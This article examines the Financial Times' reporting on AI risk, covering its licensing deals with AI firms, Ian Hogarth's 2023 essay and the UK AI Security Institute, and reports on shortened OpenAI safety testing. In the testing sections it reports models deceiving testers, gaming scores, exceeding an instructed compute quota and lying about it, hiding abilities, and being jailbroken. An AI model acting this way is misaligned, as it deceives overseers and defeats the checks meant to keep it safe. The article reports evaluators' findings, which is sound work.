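# The Financial Times on AI risk: its reporting, opinion pages and influence

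## The newspaper, its AI journalists and its ties to AI companies

The Financial Times (FT) is a daily newspaper covering business, finance and economic policy. James Sheridan founded it in London in 1888, and the Japanese media company Nikkei has owned it since 2015, when it bought it from the British group Pearson for £844 million. Roula Khalaf is its editor. Nikkei publishes no worldwide accounts for the business, so outsiders rely on internal figures that reach the press and the British subsidiary's filings. According to Press Gazette's *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025* (2026), which draws on both, the newspaper had 1.62 million paying readers in 2025, including 1.47 million digital subscribers, and the company now puts the total at 1.9 million. A figure of about 3.5 million covers the whole FT Group, including 17 specialist brands and conference attendees,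 so it is a poor guide to how many people read the newspaper's AI reporting.

That readership is modest by American standards. *At least 62 English language news publishers now have 100k+ online subs* (Tobitt, 2026) reports 4.29 million digital subscribers for The Wall Street Journal and 12.21 million for The New York Times, though about a third of the Times's subscribers pay only for products such as games and recipes. The FT's readers are unusually international. When it passed a million digital subscribers in 2022, more than half lived outside Britain and nearly a quarter in the United States, according to Digiday's *How the FT got to 1M digital subscribers*. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts the price of a subscription at £39 a month, which suits professionals and their employers better than casual readers.

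Because of the FT's paywall, many people who hear of one of its AI stories never read the original. They see a rival's summary, a headline on an aggregator, or a licensed republication, which is an FT article that another outlet prints under an agreement with the paper, sometimes translated or shortened. Ars Technica, a free American technology site, regularly republishes FT reports on AI companies in this way. Republication brings a story more readers but doesn't corroborate it, because each outlet is carrying the same reporting. A shortened version can also lose the original's qualifications.

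Only the FT's editorials speak for the newspaper. The editorial board writes them, and they appear unsigned under the label "FT View". News reports carry the names of reporters and set out what they have found, often from people whom they do not identify. Columns are signed opinion articles by regular writers, while guest essays are signed opinion articles by people outside the staff, such as the investor Ian Hogarth's 2023 warning about "God-like AI". Readers can easily miss these distinctions when an article is listed outside the FT's own site. On 16 June 2026 an FT View called the White House's controls on the AI company Anthropic capricious, and a day later an opinion piece without that label called for a global agreement on controlling AI. The aggregator QOSHE listed both under the name Financial Times, so a hurried reader could mistake the second for the paper's own position.

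A few technical terms recur in the coverage. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In safety testing, the company's staff or outsiders check a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. They sometimes test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may differ from the version released to the public.

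### The journalists and the risks they cover

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the FT made Madhumita Murgia its first artificial intelligence editor. Murgia had been the paper's European technology correspondent and had earlier worked at Wired and The Daily Telegraph. Press Gazette described the job at the time as writing about the business, policy and science of AI and lending expertise to colleagues, especially the technology reporters in San Francisco, who kept coming across AI in stories about other industries. Murgia still held the post in 2026, according to HumanX's *Madhumita Murgia*, a speaker page for a conference that April, which also mentions Murgia's work as a co-host of the FT podcast Tech Tonic.

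Murgia's book *Code Dependent* follows ordinary people in nine countries whose lives AI has already changed, whereas Hogarth's essay was about a machine that nobody had yet built. In an interview for ThePrint's *‘Neither artificial, nor intelligent’*, Murgia called her subject the "sharp end of AI". The cases include workers in Nairobi who label data for technology companies, and families in Amsterdam whose sons the city had listed as likely future offenders, partly because of an algorithm's output. Murgia argues that such systems have spread through workplaces and public services faster than institutions have learned to govern them, and that the people with the least power to contest an automated decision tend to be the ones it harms. The book made the shortlist for the first Women's Prize for Non-Fiction in 2024, according to SXSW London's *Madhumita Murgia*.

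John Thornhill, the innovation editor, writes a column on technology and has also presented Tech Tonic. Richard Waters covered Silicon Valley for many years as the paper's West Coast editor. Much of the daily reporting on AI companies comes from the San Francisco bureau. Its regular reporters in 2025 included Cristina Criddle, who wrote the April report on shortened safety testing at OpenAI, and George Hammond, who mainly covered venture capital.

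As a business newspaper, the FT covers AI risk largely through stories about money, regulation and litigation. In November 2025 it reported that large insurers were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, a sign that they found the risk hard to price. The June 2026 editorial on Anthropic warned that an opaque approach to policy in Washington might hamper AI development. The paper tends to cover harm to users through court cases. In October 2025 it revealed that OpenAI had asked the family of Adam Raine for a list of people who attended his memorial. Raine, a 16-year-old, had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents were suing the company.

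### Licences, products and events

The FT also does business with the companies in these stories. On 29 April 2024 it announced a licensing agreement with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *We’re bringing the Financial Times’ world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT can answer questions with attributed summaries and quotations from FT articles, with links to the originals, and OpenAI can use FT journalism to improve its models. The two companies also agreed to jointly develop AI products for FT readers. The FT had already bought access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the corporate version of the chatbot, for all its employees.

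Nieman Lab's *The Financial Times inks new licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024) gives further details from an OpenAI spokesperson. The licence covers the FT's archive, including paywalled articles, and allows OpenAI to train its models on it. It does not cover Nikkei's other titles. Neither side would discuss the terms, so the price remains unknown. The closest comparison in the article is the German publisher Axel Springer's three-year contract with OpenAI, which Bloomberg reported was worth tens of millions of euros.

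John Ridding, then chief executive of the FT Group, gave several reasons for signing. He said that AI companies ought to pay publishers for their material and that users benefit when chatbots draw on reliable sources. He also valued being "inside the development loop" as people found new ways to reach the news. The New York Times, by contrast, was already suing OpenAI, and eight other American newspapers also sued the company a day after the FT's announcement, as Columbia Journalism Review noted.

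By the start of 2026 the FT had still not agreed a deal covering a second consumer chatbot, according to Digiday's *‘The net is tightening’ on AI scraping*. It was, however, selling companies access to its articles for use inside their own private AI systems, a trade Digiday described as nascent. On 11 February 2026 its new chief executive, Jon Slade, announced that the paper had joined a Google programme of AI pilot projects. PPC Land called this a content licensing deal, while Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) reported that Google's agreements with publishers in the programme probably involve cash but are not licences. According to Tinworth (2026), *How the Financial Times is putting audience at the heart*, Slade said in September 2026 that the FT had done many deals with AI companies, and that its licences let it cut off the live feed of articles if a company misuses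 them or fails to credit the paper. Tinworth typed the source notes during a conference session and warned that they might contain errors.

The FT has instead been a customer of Anthropic. In March 2024 it released a test version of Ask FT, a chatbot for subscribers that ran on Anthropic's Claude model, according to The Verge's *Financial Times signs licensing deal with OpenAI*. To limit invented answers, Ask FT draws only on the paper's own articles and cites them with their dates. Early results were mixed, according to Newstex's *The Financial Times transforms archive access with Ask FT*. Slade said in 2026 that the tool was working well, but that keeping its answers accurate took hard work. Anthropic had paid no news publisher until it reached an agreement with the Associated Press in November 2026, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*.

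The FT's newsroom rules on AI date from a public letter that Khalaf wrote in May 2023. She promised that people would go on reporting and writing the FT's journalism, and that the paper would not publish photorealistic images made by AI. It might use AI to help with graphics, and would tell readers when it did. A small team would experiment with the technology and keep an internal register of its trials. Deciding how much to tell readers about such uses has proved harder than the letter suggested. In *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum*, Lohn and Simon (2025) studied the FT's approach through 13 interviews with 12 senior figures. Lohn works for the FT, so the study is partly an insider's account. It covers the disclosure of AI use, not the paper's coverage of the companies that make the tools.

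The FT also earns money from conferences. Its events arm sells tickets and sponsorship for events such as the Future of AI summit in London, and *Financial Times reports global revenue boost to £540m for 2024* (Tobitt, 2025) lists events among the parts of the business that grew in 2024. The speakers are often people the paper's reporters cover. On the sidelines of the November 2025 summit, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the FT that China was going to win the AI race, and other news organisations quickly reported the remark. The paper also runs an annual Business Book of the Year prize, and its judges have chosen a book about AI or the industry around it three times: Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* in 2015, Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* in 2024 and Stephen Witt's *The Thinking Machine*, a history of Nvidia, in 2025.

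### The conflict-of-interest objection

The objection to all this is that the FT reports on OpenAI while taking its money and using its software, which gives the newspaper a reason to cover the company less critically. Even if nobody orders a reporter to drop a story, an editor who knows that a licence is coming up for renewal might, without readers ever knowing, ask for one more source or give the article less room.

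The strength of that reason depends partly on how much OpenAI pays the FT, which neither side has published. If the fee were £8 million a year, a figure used here only for illustration, it would equal about 1.5 per cent of the FT Group's 2024 revenue of £540 million, but nearly a fifth of its operating profit of £42.2 million. Most of the fee would be profit, because licensing an existing archive costs little. The secrecy about the price therefore matters more than the revenue figures alone would suggest.

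The FT has publicly defended the agreement on mainly commercial grounds, saying that payment is fair and that attribution helps both readers and publishers. Ridding added that the paper remained committed to human journalism, but the 2024 announcement made no promises about how the newsroom would cover OpenAI, so readers must rely on the paper's general standards. According to a notice on the website of FT Strategies, its consulting arm, the FT regulates itself under its own Editorial Code of Practice. It has not joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation, the regulator to which most British national newspapers belong, so a complaint that the licence had shaped a story would go through the FT's own procedure. Disclosure within articles would be an easy partial remedy. The Next Web's *OpenAI to train LLMs on Financial Times content* (2024), which covered the agreement, disclosed in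 its first sentence that the FT owned the site.

After signing its licence agreement with OpenAI in April 2024, the FT published reports on shortened safety testing and on the Raine family that embarrassed the company. These reports are the best evidence in the paper's favour, and good evidence that the licence gave OpenAI no veto. They cannot rule out a milder effect on stories that the paper played down or never pursued. A better test would compare its OpenAI coverage before and after the agreement, alongside its coverage of AI companies that pay it nothing.

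The FT also has a financial reason to report on AI companies harshly, because it wants stricter rules for them, at least on copyright. Slade told the September 2026 conference that a single trial account had made 1.23 million requests for FT pages in eight hours. He called such unlicensed copying theft and asked for regulation to stop it. The tone of FT executives has changed as the business has changed. *News organisations are forced to accept Google AI crawlers* (Tobitt, 2024) reported that the FT's policy chief, Matt Rogerson, argued in November 2024 that Google had broken its "social contract" with publishers. Fifteen months later, when he announced the pilot, Slade commended Google "for showing up to the debate". Both men spoke for the company's business side, and neither runs the newsroom.

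## Ian Hogarth's 2023 essay and the British AI taskforce

On 12 April 2023 the FT published a guest essay by Ian Hogarth calling on governments to slow down the companies building the most powerful AI systems. Two months later the British government put him in charge of a new taskforce on AI safety. No published testimony from Hogarth or officials indicates that the essay got him the job, and several other people were advising the prime minister on AI that spring.

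### The essay's argument

Hogarth wrote as an insider who had studied engineering and machine learning at Cambridge and, since 2014, had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups in Europe and the United States, including Anthropic. His *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) opens at a London dinner, where he asked a researcher how far off AGI was and was told it was "possible from now onwards". Hogarth conceded that other estimates ran from a decade to half a century or more. He was angry that a few private companies were making decisions that might affect everyone alive, without democratic oversight.

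Hogarth defined "God-like AI" as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. He wrote that nobody had built one yet, but that it could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. He introduced the phrase as a more honest name for AGI, although he had just described AGI as a system able to do any task that people can, which is a lower bar. A reader who accepts that AGI in this weaker sense may come soon still needs a reason to expect God-like AI. Hogarth offered little beyond a prediction, in the essay's last paragraph, that someone will eventually build an AI that improves itself without human help.

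Hogarth's main evidence for the speed of AI progress was that the computing power used to train AI models had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years, doubling about every four and a half months. His chart drew on an analysis by Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and others, who found that computing power had usually doubled roughly every six months since about 2010. That rate gives a factor of about a million in a decade. The chart also shows a roughly hundredfold jump when much larger models appeared around 2016, and multiplying the two gives Hogarth's figure.

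Hogarth cited a safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4 as evidence that models could already deceive people. Researchers prompted the model to ask a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit for help with a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The exchange is evidence that GPT-4 could lie to reach a goal, but much weaker evidence that it would adopt harmful goals of its own, because the researchers had set the task.

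Work on alignment had lagged far behind. The 2021 edition of the State of AI report, an annual survey that Hogarth wrote with another investor, Nathan Benaich, had counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the main companies pursuing AGI. They made up 2 per cent of the staff at DeepMind, about 7 per cent at OpenAI and 42 per cent at Anthropic, which was then small and new. These numbers were two years old when the essay appeared, and headcount is only a rough measure of progress. More fundamentally, Hogarth argued that developers grow large models more than they program them, and so cannot demonstrate in advance how a model will behave.

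Hogarth concluded from his conversations with industry leaders that they carry on despite knowing this because they believe success would be hugely good for humanity, have persuaded themselves that the technology is safest in their own hands, and want a place in history. Investors supply the money. DeepMind had raised $23 million in 2012, whereas by 2023 at least eight organisations had raised $20 billion between them. Many of those involved privately admitted that they had no way to slow down together, and Hogarth thought they would welcome government intervention.

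Hogarth's proposals went well beyond the six-month pause on training he had endorsed in an open letter the month before. Attempts at God-like AI would face rules as strict as those for gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Narrowly useful systems would go through something like drug approval. In a thought experiment called the Island, experts could work on God-like AI only inside a sealed, highly secure facility, and could sell it only once it was "provably safe". Hogarth also wrote that nobody can yet predict how large models will behave, so this condition amounts to an indefinite ban on selling God-like AI.

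Hogarth supported turning the leading AI companies into an organisation like CERN, the intergovernmental laboratory that runs the world's largest particle accelerator, to take the profit motive out of the research. In the meantime, he wanted governments to control access to advanced chips during 2023 and to question the heads of AI companies under oath about their timelines, the security problems found in testing and their confidence in alignment. He also urged the companies to coordinate or even merge. He expected the race to continue anyway, probably until a catastrophe alerted governments to the danger.

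### Premises and objections

The case for slowing down works only if such a machine could arrive fairly soon, its makers would not know how to control it, competition prevents them from stopping on their own, and governments can restrain them without giving the lead to someone less careful. The essay quickly found admirers. Longreads, which recommends long articles, called it insightful and terrifying.

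Critics mostly rejected the idea that God-like AI is a serious prospect, and Hogarth quoted some of them himself. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, mocked people who feared it as "doomers". The Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, dismissed the danger as hype that helps companies attract attention and capital. After Hogarth joined the government, spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) called AGI fictional and compared speculation about killer AI to a conspiracy theory for posh people. Such dismissals have aged badly, because in 2026 government testers found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled hacker, who would need about 20 hours. An AI that can do this is still some way from a superintelligence that escapes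 human control, so the result supports Hogarth's view of how fast AI is progressing more than his view of where it leads.

Other critics accept that long-term dangers are worth studying but object to the attention they receive. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a position paper from a European campaign group rather than a reply to the essay, rejects AGI as the sole focus of policy. It argues that the movements most worried about AGI attract outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley. Hogarth had anticipated a similar objection, writing that present and future harms overlap and that an industry spending billions could afford to tackle both. This is a fair answer about money but a weaker one about ministers' time, which is much scarcer.

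China is another problem. Hogarth argued that the Communist Party was unlikely to let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping, and that American restrictions on chips would keep Chinese developers from racing ahead. So far they have not overtaken the American companies, but they have stayed close. The AI Security Institute, which grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, found in 2026 that the leading open models it tested, China's DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A six-month pause by American companies alone could use up most of that lead.

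A pause that included China would need an agreement between governments, as would a CERN for AI. But as James Heale reported in The Spectator just before Britain's AI summit in November 2023, the writer James Phillips had pointed out that governments had reached no consensus on whether AI was a big risk, whereas everyone understood the goal of the Covid vaccine taskforce, the model for Hogarth's.

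### Hogarth's financial stake

The objection to Hogarth personally is that he stood to profit from the alarm. Warnings about god-like machines can make the companies building them look more valuable, and strict regulation often favours firms that can afford to comply. Hogarth also planned to keep investing in alignment and safety start-ups, which would gain customers if governments demanded more of this work. Byline Times (2023) extended the suspicion to the taskforce, questioning its make-up and asking whether public money would serve private interests.

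In his defence, the essay disclosed the Anthropic shares, and its most radical proposal would probably have destroyed much of their value by moving the work to an organisation like CERN, which does not pay dividends. When the government appointed him, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, or safety tools for them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) records that he sold his stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, as well as one in Faculty that the rules did not require him to sell. He sold at the value in June 2023, when he took the job, so he gained nothing from later rises. He kept shares in Stability AI under an arrangement that prevents him from profiting personally from them.

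Hogarth gave up a large potential gain when he sold his Anthropic stake. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. That would be a 225-fold rise, although new share issues would have diluted an early investor's stake. Hogarth told the newspaper that he had a mortgage and that selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all". He also took no salary as chair, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023).

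Under the safeguards, Hogarth could still benefit indirectly from companies within the institute's scope. He remained a partner at Plural, the venture capital fund he co-founded, but promised to stay out of its decisions on those companies. He also agreed to forgo any direct economic interest in them, except where he counts as a minority, passive investor in a collective fund. Even so, he cut his ties to Anthropic more firmly than two others who worked on the policy. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who appointed him, now has advisory jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft, according to PoliticsHome. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped to design the taskforce, took a role at Anthropic in 2026 and then resigned as chair of a public research agency after an MP raised a conflict of interest, as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported.

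### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

Plans for the taskforce predated the essay. The government had promised one in March 2023, in a paper on foreign and security policy called the Integrated Review Refresh. It committed an initial £100 million on 24 April, twelve days after the essay appeared. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he surprised them by raising the risks of AI and persuaded each to let the taskforce test new models before release. On 18 June the government announced that Hogarth would chair the taskforce and report directly to Sunak and the technology secretary.

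The body began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and had become the Frontier AI Taskforce by September 2023. Sunak relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November, and Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Hogarth denied that the new name marked a change of direction, and Raywood, in *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*, quotes him saying that the institute had focused on security "from the start". In *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, MLex interpreted a later choice of interim director as a further step away from safety and towards security and defence. The institute's research programme still includes alignment and the control of AI systems that may not behave as intended.

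Some accounts wrongly say that Hogarth left in February 2025, probably because the department's register of interests ends his term as chair of the AI Safety Institute on 9 February and begins his term as chair of the AI Security Institute the next day. The register, last updated in February 2025, gives 9 December 2025 as the end of the new term, but he evidently stayed on. The New York Times described him as chair in May 2026, and the AI Security Institute still listed him on its website on 22 November 2026. That listing is not left over from an earlier year, because the same page names Jade Leung as vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) dates the announcement of her appointment to 23 September. The director is now Henry de Zoete, formerly Sunak's adviser on AI.

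The taskforce soon found that it could demand little from the AI companies. It asked for their models' weights, the numerical values a model learns in training, which anyone would need in order to copy it. The companies refused, and officials later conceded privately that asking had been a mistake. The two sides settled on testing through a chat interface. The companies agreed not to log the tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information, so they might, for example, ask about a harmless virus to judge what a model knew about a dangerous one. By January 2025, TIME reported, the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models that had not yet been released.

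It has since grown into one of the largest bodies of its kind, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. According to The New York Times, it has found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of every leading model it has examined, but it has no regulatory power and keeps much of its research private. It also cannot certify a model as safe. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out every danger. By October 2026, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

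### Did the essay lead to the appointment?

The case for a link between the essay and Hogarth's appointment rests mainly on timing. TIME called the essay viral and noted that the appointment came two months later, but did not say that one caused the other. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) does not mention the essay. It cites the State of AI report, a visiting professorship at University College London, and his record as a founder and investor. The omission is only weak evidence against a link, because citing an essay that proposed outlawing most work on God-like AI would have been awkward for a government courting AI companies.

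Hogarth was also known in British AI policy long before 2023. In his 2018 essay "AI Nationalism", published on his own website, he asked whether Britain should have blocked Google's purchase of DeepMind and whether it should now buy the company back. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, later quoted the passage in its work. Officials looking for someone who knew the technology, had the trust of its investors and believed in a strong role for the state had reason to consider him even without his FT essay.

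Other people had more direct access to Sunak. Clifford helped to design the taskforce that spring, according to TIME, and the New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis briefed the prime minister in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. Sunak told The New York Times that in the May meeting the company heads had said that the pace of development surprised even them. He now works for Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about his account. The newspaper traces the institute's origins to that meeting, but the taskforce already had its £100 million by then, so the meeting cannot explain why it was created. It may well explain why testing models before release became the taskforce's main job.

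The essay could still have helped Hogarth get the job. It had reached the FT's readership of executives and officials just as the government needed a chair for the taskforce, and it showed that a successful investor took extreme risks seriously. An email from the time, or an account from someone who helped choose Hogarth, could show whether the essay played a part.

The essay may have influenced Hogarth's appointment, but it had much less effect on the policy that followed. Hogarth had called for questioning under oath, an international project to replace the commercial race, and limits on access to chips. The government instead secured voluntary access to models and set up a team to test them. Within months of taking the job, Hogarth told TIME that the taskforce would prioritize nearer-term dangers, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

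## Reporting on safety inside AI companies

In early 2025 neither Britain nor the United States had a law requiring AI companies to publish their safety test results. Outsiders learned about the tests from the companies' own documents, from a few organisations with early access, and from insiders willing to talk to reporters. Insiders have good reason to want anonymity. The contract terms OpenAI disclosed in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) make unreleased models and their outputs confidential and require outside testers to get written approval before they publish anything.

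### The April 2025 testing report

On 11 April 2025, nearly a year after signing its licensing agreement with OpenAI, the FT reported that the company had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the paper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to examine new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that testers had up to six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that one person said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

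The FT's sources also said that the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI had promised to check for misuse by fine-tuning its models, or training them further on specialised material such as biology. This would show how dangerous a determined user could make them. The FT reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. It also reported that OpenAI often tested an early version of a model, called a checkpoint, and then released a later one, which a former technical employee called bad practice. The sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke on the record, but about the lack of any law requiring companies to tell the public what their models can do.

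Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that no agreed standard required fine-tuning, and that automation had made testing faster. With the last point, OpenAI largely conceded that testing took less time, but it disputed the inference that it had become less careful.

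Other outlets repeated the story within hours without adding their own sources, and some dropped its qualifications. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, reduced it to a cut in testing time from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said that, according to some researchers, OpenAI no longer rigorously tested for risks such as the creation of biological weapons. That is a much broader charge than failing to test fine-tuned versions. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had published GPT-4.5's results on six sets of biological and chemical questions.

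### How long testers had

OpenAI's documents show that some outside testers had very little time, but they do not confirm the claim about o3. Five days after the FT's story, OpenAI released the models with a safety report, the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). The report says that METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, tested earlier checkpoints for 15 days. METR put the period at "only three weeks", which would match OpenAI's figure if the company was counting working days.

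OpenAI gave no such figure for the other outside testers, which included the cybersecurity firm Pattern Labs, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception. One of them may have had less than a week, or OpenAI's own staff or the individual specialists it brought in may have. Nobody has published the access records that would show how long each had.

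The evidence is better for other models. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, according to OpenAI, and six with o1-preview in September 2024. The table below draws on a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help and checked only some of the entries. It quotes the companies' and testers' own documents, but leaves out the many tests whose length nobody disclosed.

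| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time stated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
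| OpenAI GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The comparison with GPT-4 is less reliable. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before the launch, but did not say how long each had the model. The FT may therefore be comparing a whole testing period of six months with the days given to a single tester. GPT-4o shows how much these measures can differ. Outside experts were testing versions of it about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024, yet insiders complained that the safety team had too little time and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Both accounts can be true if time ran short at the end, when the model was nearly finished. The FT was probably right that testing had become more hurried, but a fall from six months to a few days may exaggerate the change.

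The story also focused on OpenAI, which made an industry-wide habit look like one company's lapse. METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week in February 2025. A year later, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, recommends at least 20 working days for most such evaluations, which is longer than any period in the table.

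### How thorough the tests were

Public documents confirm that OpenAI tested checkpoints, or earlier versions of its models. METR examined earlier versions of o3, although OpenAI says it also gave outside testers the final candidates. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025. It used a nearly finished version of that model for red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and for two tests of persuasion. It ran its other tests on the final model and judged that the late changes were too small to affect the earlier results.

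Whether this matters depends on what changes after the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case in which it mattered a lot. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way of getting round its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, in only six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on the company's word. For the same release, Apollo Research examined what it called a representative final checkpoint, according to its *Scheming research*.

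The claim about fine-tuning has the strongest support. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result only for the older GPT-4o. On 15 April, four days after the FT's story, the company revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its tests for catastrophic risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). He welcomed the revision overall but called this change a quiet reduction in the company's commitments. OpenAI must have been working on the document before the story appeared, so the change is better read as confirmation of the FT's account than as a response to it.

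OpenAI still did some of this work. Later in 2025 it fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. OpenAI said it also let the biosecurity group SecureBio test a version of GPT-5 that does not refuse harmful requests. Removing refusals reveals the capabilities a model already has, but not those it could gain from further training.

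The revised framework also lends some support to the FT's explanation. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so by its own account competition can affect its safety standards. Only internal messages or the people who made the decision could show whether competition set the timetable for o3.

No one outside OpenAI can say how much the tests of o3 missed, though they did find misbehaviour. METR caught the model tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at one programming task, in some cases by replacing the timer so that its code appeared to run faster. Apollo Research told the model not to change its computing quota, but it raised the quota from 100 credits to 500 and lied about it. Neither organisation thought that o3 posed a serious risk of catastrophe. But METR warned that a model's outputs might not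 reveal that it was hiding its abilities, and that pre-release testing was not enough on its own, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. If so, access to a model's reasoning and to the company's internal records may be more useful than another week of testing.

OpenAI's November 2025 account of external testing sets no minimum time for testing, so it barely addresses the FT's main complaint. It does show that the testers' reports are an imperfect check on the newspaper's reporting, because OpenAI reviews and approves them before publication and offers to pay all its outside testers, though never on condition of a particular result. METR takes no money for this work, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max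 in November 2025, it relied partly on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified.

Access had improved by June 2026. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the model's raw reasoning, the final checkpoint and a version without guardrails, and OpenAI told it about AI misbehaviour inside the company. The model cheated so often that METR still could not produce a reliable measurement. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a human about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR said that OpenAI's review had not altered its conclusions, but that the company had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information.

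OpenAI also says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening the model's defences. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that in August 2026 the company slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of risk in its own framework. None of this disproves what the FT's sources said about 2025, because a company can rush one model and hold back a later one.

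### The talks with Chinese experts

In January 2024 the FT reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had taken part in two unpublicised meetings with Chinese AI experts in Geneva, in July and October 2023. The Chinese side included people from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The paper's sources included several people who attended. One attendee said anonymously that the White House and officials in Britain and China knew about the talks. The companies declined to comment.

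Unlike the testing report, this story had a named source who had organised the events it described. Salman Shaikh, whose mediation group convened the meetings, explained their purpose on the record, which makes it very likely that they took place. His account is weaker support for the claim about governments, which depended on the unnamed participant, and weaker still for any suggestion that the talks achieved much. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in the same city in May 2024, but nothing public shows that the private meetings led to them.

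### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid". Within about a day, the FT and several rivals reported that investors were pushing for his return, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Altman was back in charge within five days, which supported these reports.

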